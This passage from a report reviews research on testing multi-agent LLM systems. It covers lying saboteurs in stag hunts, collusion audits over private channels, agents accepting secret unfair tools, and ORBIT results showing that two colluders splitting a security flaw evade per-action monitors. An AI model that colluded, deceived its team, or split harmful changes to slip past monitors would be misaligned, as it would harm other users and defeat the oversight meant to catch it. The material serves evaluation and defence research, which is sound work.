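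| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

After one round, the agents had evidence that one of them was lying, but many kept hunting stag. With one liar, the others averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently to hare and earned 2.42, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying to cooperate and earned 0.45.

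This difference was fairly stable for most models, but not all. GPT-4o always switched permanently in two groups of four, but did so in fewer than half of its games in groups of five and six. This is another reason to test the actual group before deployment.

A hare hunter gains nothing by lying, as in the original two-player stag hunt, so the liar here is a saboteur. El Mir and colleagues report that the liar that hunted hare only half the time earned 11% more than its partners (2.64 against 2.37), but the uncertainty on each figure is over 0.7, so the difference may be due to chance. The liar would have earned 3 by always hunting hare.

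Redundant messages are useful only if the task can succeed without the faulty agent. None of the defences above could have prevented the failure in the stag hunt, because all four agents, including the liar, have to cooperate to catch the stag. If any three agents were enough, the honest agents could ignore the liar and catch the stag without it.

### Who can hear whom

El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each agent could see, in games with no lying agent. In the ring, each agent saw the words of its two neighbours. In the star, a central agent saw every word, while the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

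| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told about the visibility rule | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The comparison only partly supports the paper's conclusion that cooperation fails because agents worry about what they cannot see. The same missing information did little harm when agents did not know about it, but the instructions also differed in other ways. Agents that knew the rule were also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?" and told to consider what unseen players might have said. The instructions for the other agents left out the number of players. Even when every word was visible, cooperation differed by 30 percentage points between the two versions. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both versions and leave out the question.

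Keeping agents uninformed would be a risky way to improve cooperation. The uninformed groups contained no liar, so their trust was never misplaced. Those agents also could not see what players hidden from them had done, so a hidden liar could have kept causing failures without being identified.

When agents in the star knew the rule and one of them lied, the others hunted stag 13% of the time if the liar was in the centre and 28% if it was not, compared with 50% when all words were visible. Restricting which words agents could see explains most of this drop, since agents in the star hunted stag only 24% of the time even without a liar. El Mir and colleagues argue, however, that the star compounds the damage done by the liar. Cooperating less also protected the agents, because cooperation could not succeed. They averaged 2.2 to 2.6 points in the star, compared with 1.5 when everyone could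 hear the liar.

### Why free text weakens the guarantees

The proofs for Byzantine agreement and IBGP assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly. Mao and colleagues suggest that LLM agents could do so from instructions in a prompt, and that any agent that fails to would count as malicious. They did not test this, and counting failures this way could quickly use up the number of malicious agents the protocol can tolerate. El Mir and colleagues found that in 29 of 12,600 decisions (0.2%), an agent's reasoning supported one action but its answer was the other. At that rate, ten agents making five decisions each would produce at least one such error about 11% of the time. If the agents share a model, one confusing sentence could also cause many of them to fail at once.

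Protocols that count votes also need a way to tell when two messages mean the same thing. Ones and zeros are easy to count, but LLM agents in the stag hunt broadcast words such as "commit", "pledge" and "Together". In one game, GPT-4o recognised that every player had said "stag" in some form, but treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty and hunted hare. AME has a similar problem, because written plans have no median and two plans rarely match word for word. Another model could sort the plans into categories, but the whole defence would then depend on that model.

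Free text can also contain instructions, so a false message may lead the reader to disregard all other messages, whereas a false number has a limited effect on a calculation. AME can limit the damage if the model reads each sample in a separate conversation, because a false message then reaches only the samples that include it. This protection fails if the model reads all the messages together, or if it stores a false claim in a memory that it uses for every later sample.

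A signature covers only a message's exact wording, so it does not verify a summary. An agent that relays a summary would have to attach the signed original, and the recipient would have to check the summary against it.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to exceed the classical limits: its method for LLM agents stayed accurate on mathematical reasoning and safety assessment with 85.7% of agents (six out of seven) faulty. No rule could achieve this against every possible attack if the agents can be told apart only by what they say, because six colluding agents could behave exactly as six honest agents would if a different answer were correct. The method must therefore benefit from some difference between the honest agents and the particular faulty ones in the tests, such as how confident they are or whether their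 answers can be checked. This may be useful in practice, but it does not guarantee protection against an attacker that learns to imitate honest agents.

Designers can recover part of the guarantee by separating discussion from decisions. Agents could discuss a plan in ordinary language, then each submit a signed vote for one option on a fixed list, and conventional software would count the votes. A lying agent could then no longer exploit ambiguous wording or miscounted votes, but it could still use the discussion to persuade honest agents to vote for the wrong plan.

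## How a simulated test is built: environment, partners and scores

The details of a simulation can affect its result as much as the mechanism under test, as El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt showed with two versions of its instructions. Designers therefore need to choose the environment, partners and score as carefully as the mechanism.

### From a failure to a score

The machine-sharing problem used earlier to explain mediators can show the steps. Agents with routine jobs claimed urgency to get the early slot, so the operator lengthened the late slot to make honesty worthwhile for them. A test of this change could go as follows:

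1. State the failure. An urgent job waits because a routine job took the early slot.
2. Choose the task. Two agents, two slots and the payoffs used earlier are enough to produce the failure.
3. Fix what the agents know. Each knows the mediator's rule and its own job, but not the other agent's job. If the task repeats, the agents should not know which round is the last.
4. Set the channel. Each agent sends the mediator one word, "urgent" or "routine", and cannot contact the other agent.
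5. Choose the partners. These could be copies of the same model, different models, and a script that always claims urgency.
6. Run the same task without the mechanism.
7. Measure harm and usefulness. Count the urgent jobs that had to wait, and add up the value of all the work.

The comparison in step 6 needs a baseline with the longer slot and no reports. Before the change, both agents always claim urgency, the mediator assigns the slots at random, and the two jobs are worth 3.5 in total on average. With the longer slot, the total would rise to 4.5 even with random assignment, because the agents have more machine time. Honest reports raise it to 5.25, so they add only 0.75. Without the baseline, a tester could mistakenly credit honesty with the full increase of 1.75.

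Step 7 needs two measures because a mechanism can often prevent harm by preventing useful work as well. A mediator could keep urgent jobs from waiting behind routine ones by rejecting every routine job, agents could avoid leaking information in messages by sending none, and cars could avoid collisions with each other by never moving.

### What each kind of environment leaves out

| Environment | What the tester controls | What is missing |
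|---|---|---|
| Payoff matrix | Actions, payoffs and information | Time, context and the need to work out what others want |
| Grid world with many time steps | Map, rules and rewards | Ordinary language, and any action the designer did not program |
| Text world run by a language model | Setting, roles and goals | Exact rules, because the model decides what happens |
| Sandbox with real tools | Software, data and permissions | Known payoffs, and the people and systems outside |

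A payoff matrix lets the tester calculate the equilibria and compare them with what the agents do. A grid world spreads a similar choice over many steps. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid world where an agent can pick apples alone for a small reward or pick pears with a teammate for a larger one. This resembles the stag hunt, but opponents compete for the same fruit, and an agent can observe what the others do before committing.

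In a text world, each agent describes what it wants to do. A language model acting as game master decides what happens and tells the agents. Agents can attempt things the designer never thought of, but the game master may judge similar attempts differently, which adds error to the scores.

A sandbox is an isolated computer system where agents use real software, such as email or a database, with invented data. A program can check afterwards which files changed and which messages went out. For agents that use tools, a sandbox is the closest of the four to deployment. But the tester usually cannot calculate what a self-interested agent would do, because nobody has assigned a payoff to every outcome.

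### Familiar surroundings, unfamiliar partners

An agent may do well in a test only because it has practised with the other agents in it. Melting Pot, a set of tests used mainly with reinforcement learning agents, deals with this by separating the environment (the substrate) from the other agents in it (the background population). A test scenario combines the two. The agents under test (the focal population) train in the substrate but first meet the background population in the test.

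*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the test aims to isolate how well agents cope with unfamiliar individuals. Suppose a group trained in the orchard has learned always to meet at the northern pear tree, and collects every pear in self-play. The group would score lower with a background population that waits at the southern tree, because those partners don't share its convention. The orchard is the same, so only the unfamiliar partners could explain the lower score. The test usually mixes unfamiliar agents with familiar ones.

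Programming a varied set of partners by hand takes a lot of work. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes the original version, used reinforcement learning to reduce this work and produced about 85 scenarios. It also proposed adding newer agents to the background populations as learning methods improve. This would keep the test difficult, but scores from different versions would no longer be comparable.

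Partners reserved for the final test are called held-out partners. They are useful only while developers can't train against them, so a public benchmark needs new ones from time to time.

Wang and colleagues change more at once by combining new surroundings and goals with new teammates and opponents in their test scenarios. An agent trained on apples and pears may have to catch fish with unfamiliar partners. This is closer to what a deployed agent might face, but a tester can't tell from a low score which change caused it. To find out, the tester could also run the agent with new partners in the old environment and with old partners in the new one.

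### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the same separation to LLM agents. Concordia is an open-source platform for text worlds. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 25 teams submitted agents for five of these worlds:

| World | Problem |
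|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub, which may turn out to be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt |
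| State Formation | Village leaders negotiate a defensive alliance and have to satisfy their own villagers |

Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied only the surrounding code, which managed memory, calculations and prompts. This prevented richer teams from winning by using a stronger model.

The organisers tested each agent in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent form the majority, and the test shows whether they keep cooperating when outsiders are present. In visitor mode, the agent is in the minority and has to adapt to the majority's habits. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with different settings and partners.

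Each agent was scored on its own return, as judged by a language model, in worlds designed so that agents would usually do well by finding mutual gains. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest return theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. An uncooperative partner can put that maximum out of reach, so some of the shortfall from 1 may have been unavoidable. The comparison with a baseline called the "rational agent" is easier to interpret, and only five agents did significantly better than it.

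Before the contest, the organisers labelled each world with the skills it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. These estimates are uncertain because there were eight labels and only five worlds. For example, Reality Show was the only world labelled for following conventions, so agents may have struggled with something else in it. Smith and colleagues also found agents that lost track of their task or acted selfishly, and contestants reported that agents' actions often did not match what they had said.

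### How the choice of partners changed the ranking

The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, a rating system from chess in which ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. MegaMind, an agent that chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, came first with 1588. The top five and the baseline then played each other, and MegaMind came last with 1433, below the baseline's 1459. The agent that had been fourth won. It looked for common ground with its partners while keeping its own profit in mind.

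In the first ranking, MegaMind led the eventual winner by 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would be expected to beat that winner only 53% of the time. Three other ranking methods placed MegaMind fourth in the final and the baseline last, but all of them gave the same winner.

Some teams also designed their agents around the structure of the test. In resident mode, most of the other players are copies of the agent being tested, so the agent Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it detected other Sherlocks. Secret AIgent also tried to detect its own copies and cooperate with them. Sherlock finished 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th out of 26 by Elo, so the approach did not earn either a high rank here. But a resident score alone does not show whether an agent cooperates generally or only with copies of itself, which could amount to collusion in other settings.

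Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The low average may therefore partly reflect how the teams developed their agents. The result is also weak evidence about current models, because the contest used a small model from 2024. Like the promise experiments, the contest had no condition without messages, so it did not measure how much communication helped.

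### Turning safety risks into games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead placed simple games inside stories about AI risks. They began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of such risks. The language model GPT-5.1 selected 604 that involve strategic interaction and matched each with every suitable game from a list of six. For each of the resulting 1,816 pairs, it wrote the story from both players' points of view and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. It then graded the stories for realism and correct structure, and 1,535 passed. In one story based on the prisoner's dilemma, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster.

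Because GPT-5.1 both wrote and graded the stories, Cobben and colleagues checked them in other ways. A program confirmed that 99.7% of the stories had payoffs with the intended structure. Two people read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed on the type of game in 26. This suggests readers can recognise the games, but it is not evidence that the situations are realistic.

Each of the 15 models tested recommended an action for each player in a separate conversation. The pair of answers counted as a success if it produced the highest possible total payoff.

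| Game | Stories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict (one option is best for both) | 28 | 100% |
| **All stories** | **1,535** | **61%** |

Individual models ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Like the CoopEval scores, the total leaves out people outside the game. In one story, two psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients through consent for a drug trial. The patients have no payoff of their own, although the best outcome for the psychiatrists also protects the patients.

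### How the wording changed the result

Cobben and colleagues also presented the same games in different ways. When they added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, both players defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games, compared with 32% when the models saw only the stories.

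A test that uses only payoff matrices may exaggerate how much a mechanism helps, because agents in such a test defect far more often before the mechanism is added. This may apply to CoopEval, whose conditions are probably a better fit for a trading agent that works with numbers than for an assistant that reads emails.

In the Coordination games with visible payoffs, models matched 85% of the time when both players saw the options in the same order. Shuffling the order reduced this by 10.5 points, so the models had partly been coordinating by picking the first option. Deployed agents may see the same options in different orders and would then lose this advantage.

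### Mechanisms described in a sentence

To test mechanisms, the researchers added a short text to each story and ran six models. The text might tell the player that the other side had announced its action or signed a contract to take it, or that a mediator had recommended an action to the player. No agent sent a message, and nobody enforced a contract.

The average success rate rose by 31 percentage points with the mediator, from 62% to 93%, and by only 3 points with contracts. This is weak evidence about how real mediators and contracts compare, because the mediator's text named the action that the player should take, and that action was always part of a jointly good outcome. Models that simply followed the advice would therefore succeed, whereas a payoff-maximising agent would ignore it in a prisoner's dilemma. A useful control would be a mediator that recommended the harmful action, since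 a model that followed it equally often would be obeying the mediator rather than using better judgement.

In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Each player read that the other would swerve, and the best reply to a driver who swerves is to go straight. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have prevented this, but the text only told each player that the other had signed and left both free to go straight. The rise in crashes therefore shows the danger of a false assurance rather than of contracts themselves.

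### Cross-play without adaptation

Because the models had no information about who the other player was, Cobben and colleagues could combine answers from different models without running new games. The average success rate was 57% in these mixed pairs, compared with 63% when each model played itself. Both figures exclude answers the researchers could not interpret. The success rate fell most for the most cooperative models, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 88% to 67%.

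Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose one model cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, independently. Two copies of the first both cooperate in 81% of games, two copies of the second in 1%, and a mixed pair in 9%. When each model is paired with the other instead of a copy of itself, mutual cooperation falls by 72 percentage points for the first and rises by 8 for the second, although neither behaves any differently. This kind of cross-play shows whether fixed habits are compatible. Testing whether agents can adapt to a partner requires several rounds, as in the Concordia worlds.

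### What an average can hide

Suppose a tester has each of three agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every agent, including a copy of itself, with the payoffs used at the start. One agent always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat, and one always defects. The first three columns of numbers give each agent's payoff per round against each partner.

| Agent | Against cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against defector | Average | Worst case | Partners' average | Average total for the pair |
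|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 1.73 | 3.37 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.37 |

The defector has the highest average because it scores 3 points per round against the cooperator, which gets nothing. The defector's partners average only 0.63. A leaderboard of only the agents' own averages would not show this, or how much the ranking depends on the cooperator. Without the cooperator, the defector would average 1.1 and tit-for-tat 1.45.

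The worst-case payoff also favours the defector, since an agent that never cooperates can't be exploited. This measure is useful when one bad encounter could be disastrous, but it doesn't count what an agent gives up in other encounters. For example, two copies of the defector earn 1 each, while two tit-for-tat agents earn 2 each.

The agent that always cooperates ranks first on group welfare because its pairs produce the highest totals. But group welfare doesn't measure how a pair divides its points. When the cooperator meets the defector, they produce 3 points per round, and the defector gets all of them. Tit-for-tat scores lower because it defends itself against the defector, and that pair produces only 2.1 points per round. An operator who chose agents by group welfare would therefore deploy the one that is easiest to exploit.

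Adding up payoffs also assumes that one agent's points are worth the same as another's. This matters in GT-HarmBench's Chicken stories, where mutual caution often produces barely more in total than an outcome where one side gives way. Cobben and colleagues replaced the payoffs with random ones that kept each player's order of preference. In 67% of the redraws for Chicken, a different set of outcomes had the highest total, and models' overall success rates fell by 8 percentage points on average. The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates, since no model moved by more than two places.

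Publishing the whole grid, with both agents' payoffs in every pairing, would let readers see who gains at whose expense.

### Scoring the conversation itself

Payoffs also reveal little about what agents said to each other. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, propose a score for the dialogue that does not depend on the result of the task. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{CORE}=\frac{H}{\log K_{\max}}\times(1-r)^{\alpha}\times(1-s)^{\beta}$$

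The first factor measures how evenly the conversation is spread over different themes or styles. In it, *H* is the entropy of that spread and *K*ₘₐₓ is the maximum number of clusters. The variable *r* is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once, and *s* is the average similarity in meaning between consecutive messages. The exponents α and β come from the text and describe how unevenly it uses words and how quickly its vocabulary grows. The score runs from 0 to 1, and varied conversations score higher.

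Pandey and colleagues generated 5,760 short dialogues between pairs drawn from eight small open models. They gave each pair a one-sentence instruction to solve a puzzle together, outwit each other in a negotiation, or chat. The average CORE score was 0.247 for chatting, 0.163 for cooperation and 0.155 for competition. Scores for different pairs typically varied by about 0.16 around these averages, so CORE barely distinguishes cooperating agents from competing ones.

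CORE does detect stuck conversations. In one published example, two negotiators kept telling each other that they had a great deal to offer, and the pair scored 0.004. Such loops can stall a task, so a sudden drop in the score could be a useful warning.

A high CORE score does not show that the messages are true. One pair of agents scored 0.407 while discussing how to decode a grid of numbers, and each agent reported finding a sequence in it. The prompt mentioned a puzzle but did not include one, so the agents had invented both the grid and their findings. CORE also does not check whether a message leaks a secret or whether agents do what they announced.

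Some safe habits would lower the score. Suppose two agents have an evenness of 0.8, repeat 40% of their word sequences and have an average similarity of 0.5. With α = 2 and β = 0.6, close to the published averages, they score 0.19. If they started repeating each instruction back to confirm it, repetition might rise to 70% and similarity to 0.8. Their score would fall to 0.03, although they would be less likely to misunderstand each other. The fixed-format position reports that cars exchange to avoid collisions would score close to zero for the same reason.

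## Simulated audits of collusion and information leaks

Evaluators look for collusion and information leaks in simulated audits, where they can read every channel and compare what agents write with what they do.

Collusion is hard to identify because a team is supposed to coordinate. Two agents that agree privately on who will do which job may be saving everyone time, or they may be keeping the best jobs for themselves. An auditor therefore has to measure how much the agreement harms the rest of the team.

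### A shared task with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses allocation tasks in which all agents are supposed to maximise one total score. In one task, LLM agents act for software engineers, and each can claim at most one ticket (a piece of work). All agents can see every ticket's size and priority, but each knows only its own skills and free hours. The team gains points for completing tickets, especially high-priority ones, and loses points when an agent takes work it does badly or has no time for, or when two agents claim the same ticket. In the other tasks, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies, and assistants arrange meetings.

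The tests run on Terrarium, open-source software that gives agents shared message boards and lets the tester choose who can read each one. The agents discuss the work for several rounds, then each commits to a choice. Because every choice takes effect in a single step, an auditor can calculate what the score would have been under different choices without running the agents again.

### Measuring the loss

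Regret is the gap between the value of a reference outcome and the value that the agents reached:

$$\text{regret}=F(x_{\text{ref}})-F(x)$$

Here *F* is the team's score, *x* is the set of choices the agents made, and *x*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the reference set. If the reference set scores 10 and the agents score 7, the regret is 3. To compare tasks of different sizes, the researchers divide regret by the difference between the best and worst scores. A regret of 3 becomes 0.3 if scores range from 0 to 10, and 0.5 if they range from 4 to 10.

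Even honest agents may fall short of the best possible score, so how strongly a low score suggests collusion depends on what it is compared with. Suppose agents with a private channel score 7 out of a possible 10, and the same agents score 8 without it. Two of the three lost points are then ordinary mistakes, and only the third is possible evidence of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ran each group with and without the channel.

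A loss for the team also doesn't show who gained. For this, the researchers calculate how much more each agent *i* could have earned by changing only its own choice:

$$\delta_i(x)=\max_{x_i'}\,r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x)$$

In this formula, *rᵢ* is the agent's share of the reward and *x₋ᵢ* is everyone else's choices. The coalition advantage is the average δ of the other agents minus the average δ of the suspected colluders. If two colluders each missed out on 0.5 points and the others each missed out on 2, the advantage is 1.5.

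GPT-5.4 also read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Together, the two measures separate three patterns:

| | Colluders gain an advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages show collusion** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

### Results from nineteen models

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. In one condition, the instructions described the channel neutrally and did not mention collusion. In another, the instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The table shows how many of the nineteen models changed compared with runs without a private channel.

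| | No instruction to collude | Instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The evidence from actions is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that most models show a propensity to collude when they get a private channel. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise in advantage by chance, and 11 or more would do so about 32% of the time. The average advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is compatible with no change.

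The evidence from messages is statistically stronger, with the average rating rising by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). But the rating can also rise for harmless reasons. In one published message, an agent claims one job, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. Two of the rating model's three prompts also cover attempts to influence agents on other channels, and such attempts are hardly possible when there is only one channel. Adding a channel could therefore raise the rating even if the agents' intentions stayed the same.

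The private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. A better comparison would give the pair an extra channel that everyone else can read.

For one model, GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers increased the number of random starting conditions from 10 to 50, and the advantage rose by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the smaller test, so chance may have inflated the result, especially if the 50 include the original 10. They present the result as exploratory.

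### Why plans did not become actions

Some agents agreed to collude but then made choices that gained them nothing, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Using Kimi K2 agents, they tested one possible explanation, that other agents had already claimed the tickets the colluders wanted. When the colluders were allowed to choose first, their advantage barely improved, and they didn't take the better choices available to them.

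Collusion can also fail in execution. Some colluders tried to steer the rest of the team by claiming authority or offering favours, then picked the same ticket as each other and incurred the penalty for duplicates. In the worst cases, the colluders' own regret rose to more than 2.6 times its level without persuasion. Detailed instructions to deceive gave colluders less advantage than a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward. Colluders may also have little to gain in this task, because a ticket that suits an agent's skills is often the one the team would want it to take anyway.

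An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm in these cases. The plans are still a useful warning, since a more capable model might carry them out.

### Where an agent sits in the system

In the hospital task, the damage depended on which agents colluded. When a coalition that included the agent controlling the departments' shared supplies tried to sabotage the system, normalised regret reached 0.16 to 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in ordinary runs. Coalitions of departments alone had fewer ways to cause harm, and their sabotage raised regret to 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi K2.

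Nakamura and colleagues also tested two countermeasures. In the ticket task, a monitoring model read the private channel and posted any suspicious exchange on the public board. Over 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, this cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor flags any private agreement about who takes which ticket, even if it harms no one. They tested it only on colluding agents, so the result does not show how often it would expose harmless coordination.

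In the meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim about when someone was free. Giving every agent a reliable record of that person's availability meant they no longer had to decide whom to believe, and acceptance of the claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none, even though the false messages continued.

### Changing one factor at a time

A countermeasure that works in one simulation may fail in another because the agents, the network or the attack is different. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, built a framework that lets a tester change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed. It extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The tester chooses:

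- a network, such as a star in which one agent directs the others
- how much each agent can see of the others' past actions and reasoning
- an attack, such as a harmful request from a user, instructions hidden in a file, a compromised agent or a colluding pair
- a defence, or none

The tasks include coding, web browsing, desktop work, customer service and the allocation problems from Colosseum. Terrarium's agents communicate only through message boards, whereas ORBIT allows any pattern of links between agents and gives them real software to use inside isolated containers.

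A judging model scores each agent 0 if it refused to take part in the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without carrying them out, and 1 if it carried them out. For *n* agents with scores *Cᵢ*, propagation depth is the average:

$$PD=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

An attack succeeds if at least one agent scores 1. If three agents score 1, 0.5 and 0, the depth is 0.5 and the attack succeeds. If all three score 0.5, the depth is the same, but the attack fails because none of them acted. In a group of ten, one agent that does all the damage gives a depth of 0.1, so the harm can be large even when the depth is low.

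Four networks, five levels of memory, four attacks, and four defences or none make 400 combinations. A run of 50 coding tasks cost about $41, so testing every combination would cost about $16,000 for one model on one kind of task. Hagag and colleagues tested about 90 conditions across all their tasks and models. Changing one factor at a time is cheaper, but it shows that factor's effect only at the chosen settings of the others. For example, a defence tested in a star network may work differently in a network of equals.

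### A defence that stopped one agent but not two

The clearest result in ORBIT comes from a coding task in which several agents fix different problems in the same software. In one version, a compromised (Byzantine) agent also tries to insert a security flaw. In another, two agents each make a change that is harmless alone, but the two changes together create the flaw. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

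| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security warning in the instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also considers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that reads untrusted text | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian each cut the compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points, but neither measurably protected against the colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluder's actions can look innocent in isolation. The guardian's failure suggests that remembering earlier actions is not enough. To find a flaw split between two agents' changes, a checker has to examine the changes together, for example by testing the combined software.

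The monitor may have reduced collusion slightly, since each percentage comes from only 50 tasks and the interval for collusion under the monitor runs from 19% to 44%. But it clearly worked less well against collusion than against one agent, because the same proportional reduction would have lowered the success rate to 5%. The attacks also followed fixed templates, and the researchers warn that an attacker who adapted to a defence would probably do better.

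In the ticket task, the coalition earned 6.1 points less per agent than the others even without a defence, so the defences had no advantage to prevent. This result cannot be compared directly with the advantage of 3.80 in Colosseum's monitoring test, because the two frameworks tested different models and define advantage differently. ORBIT subtracts the other agents' average reward from the coalition's. Suppose two colluders each earn 4, the most they could have earned, while the others earn 6 but could have earned 8. The advantage is −2 by ORBIT's definition and +2 by Colosseum's.

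### What protection costs

A defence can also make agents worse at legitimate tasks. Hagag and colleagues measured this by running the same tasks without an attack. The defence with a separate reader lowered the solve rate on coding problems by 9.2 percentage points. It protects the main agent by giving it summaries instead of the original text, but the summaries leave out details the agent needs.

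The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but agents usually recovered by retrying, and the number of problems they solved did not change measurably. Retries still take time and money, and would be harder to accept in tasks where delay causes harm. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms, but the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

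### Agents that choose a secret tool

In Colosseum, the experimenters gave the private channel to agents that had not asked for it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead let agents decide whether they wanted one, in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge increases a player's risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and can freeze one another for a few steps.

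One agent is offered either a private channel or secret strategic hints. In the baseline version, the agent is told explicitly that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it picks a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. Neither agent loses anything by refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. The experimenters then changed the wording of the offer, and separately offered fair tools that every player could use. Each cell below gives the acceptance rates for the channel and the hints, except in the last column, which gives the rates for two fair tools.

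| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | With ethical concerns | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% | 96%, 95% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

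Refusing the unfair offer therefore does not show that a model will refuse the tool itself. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The difference matters because someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to label the tool unfair.

Qwen and Claude, the two models that refused the unfair tools, may have done so for different reasons. Under the earlier wording, Qwen accepted fair tools every time, while Claude turned those down too. Under neutral wording, however, both models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so wording can change a model's answer even when fairness isn't an issue.

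Accepting the tool also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is willing to cheat. The baseline offer comes from the game's designer, so a model might reasonably treat the tool as part of the rules. When the experimenters removed the designer from the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and the small Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to zero. Most of the other models that had accepted still did. Removing the instruction to maximise points reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but the model still always accepted the channel.

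GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every offer of hints, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of those cases and Claude always declined, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. A tester who reported only the acceptance rate would miss this protection, which depends on which other models are in the group.

### What the alliances did

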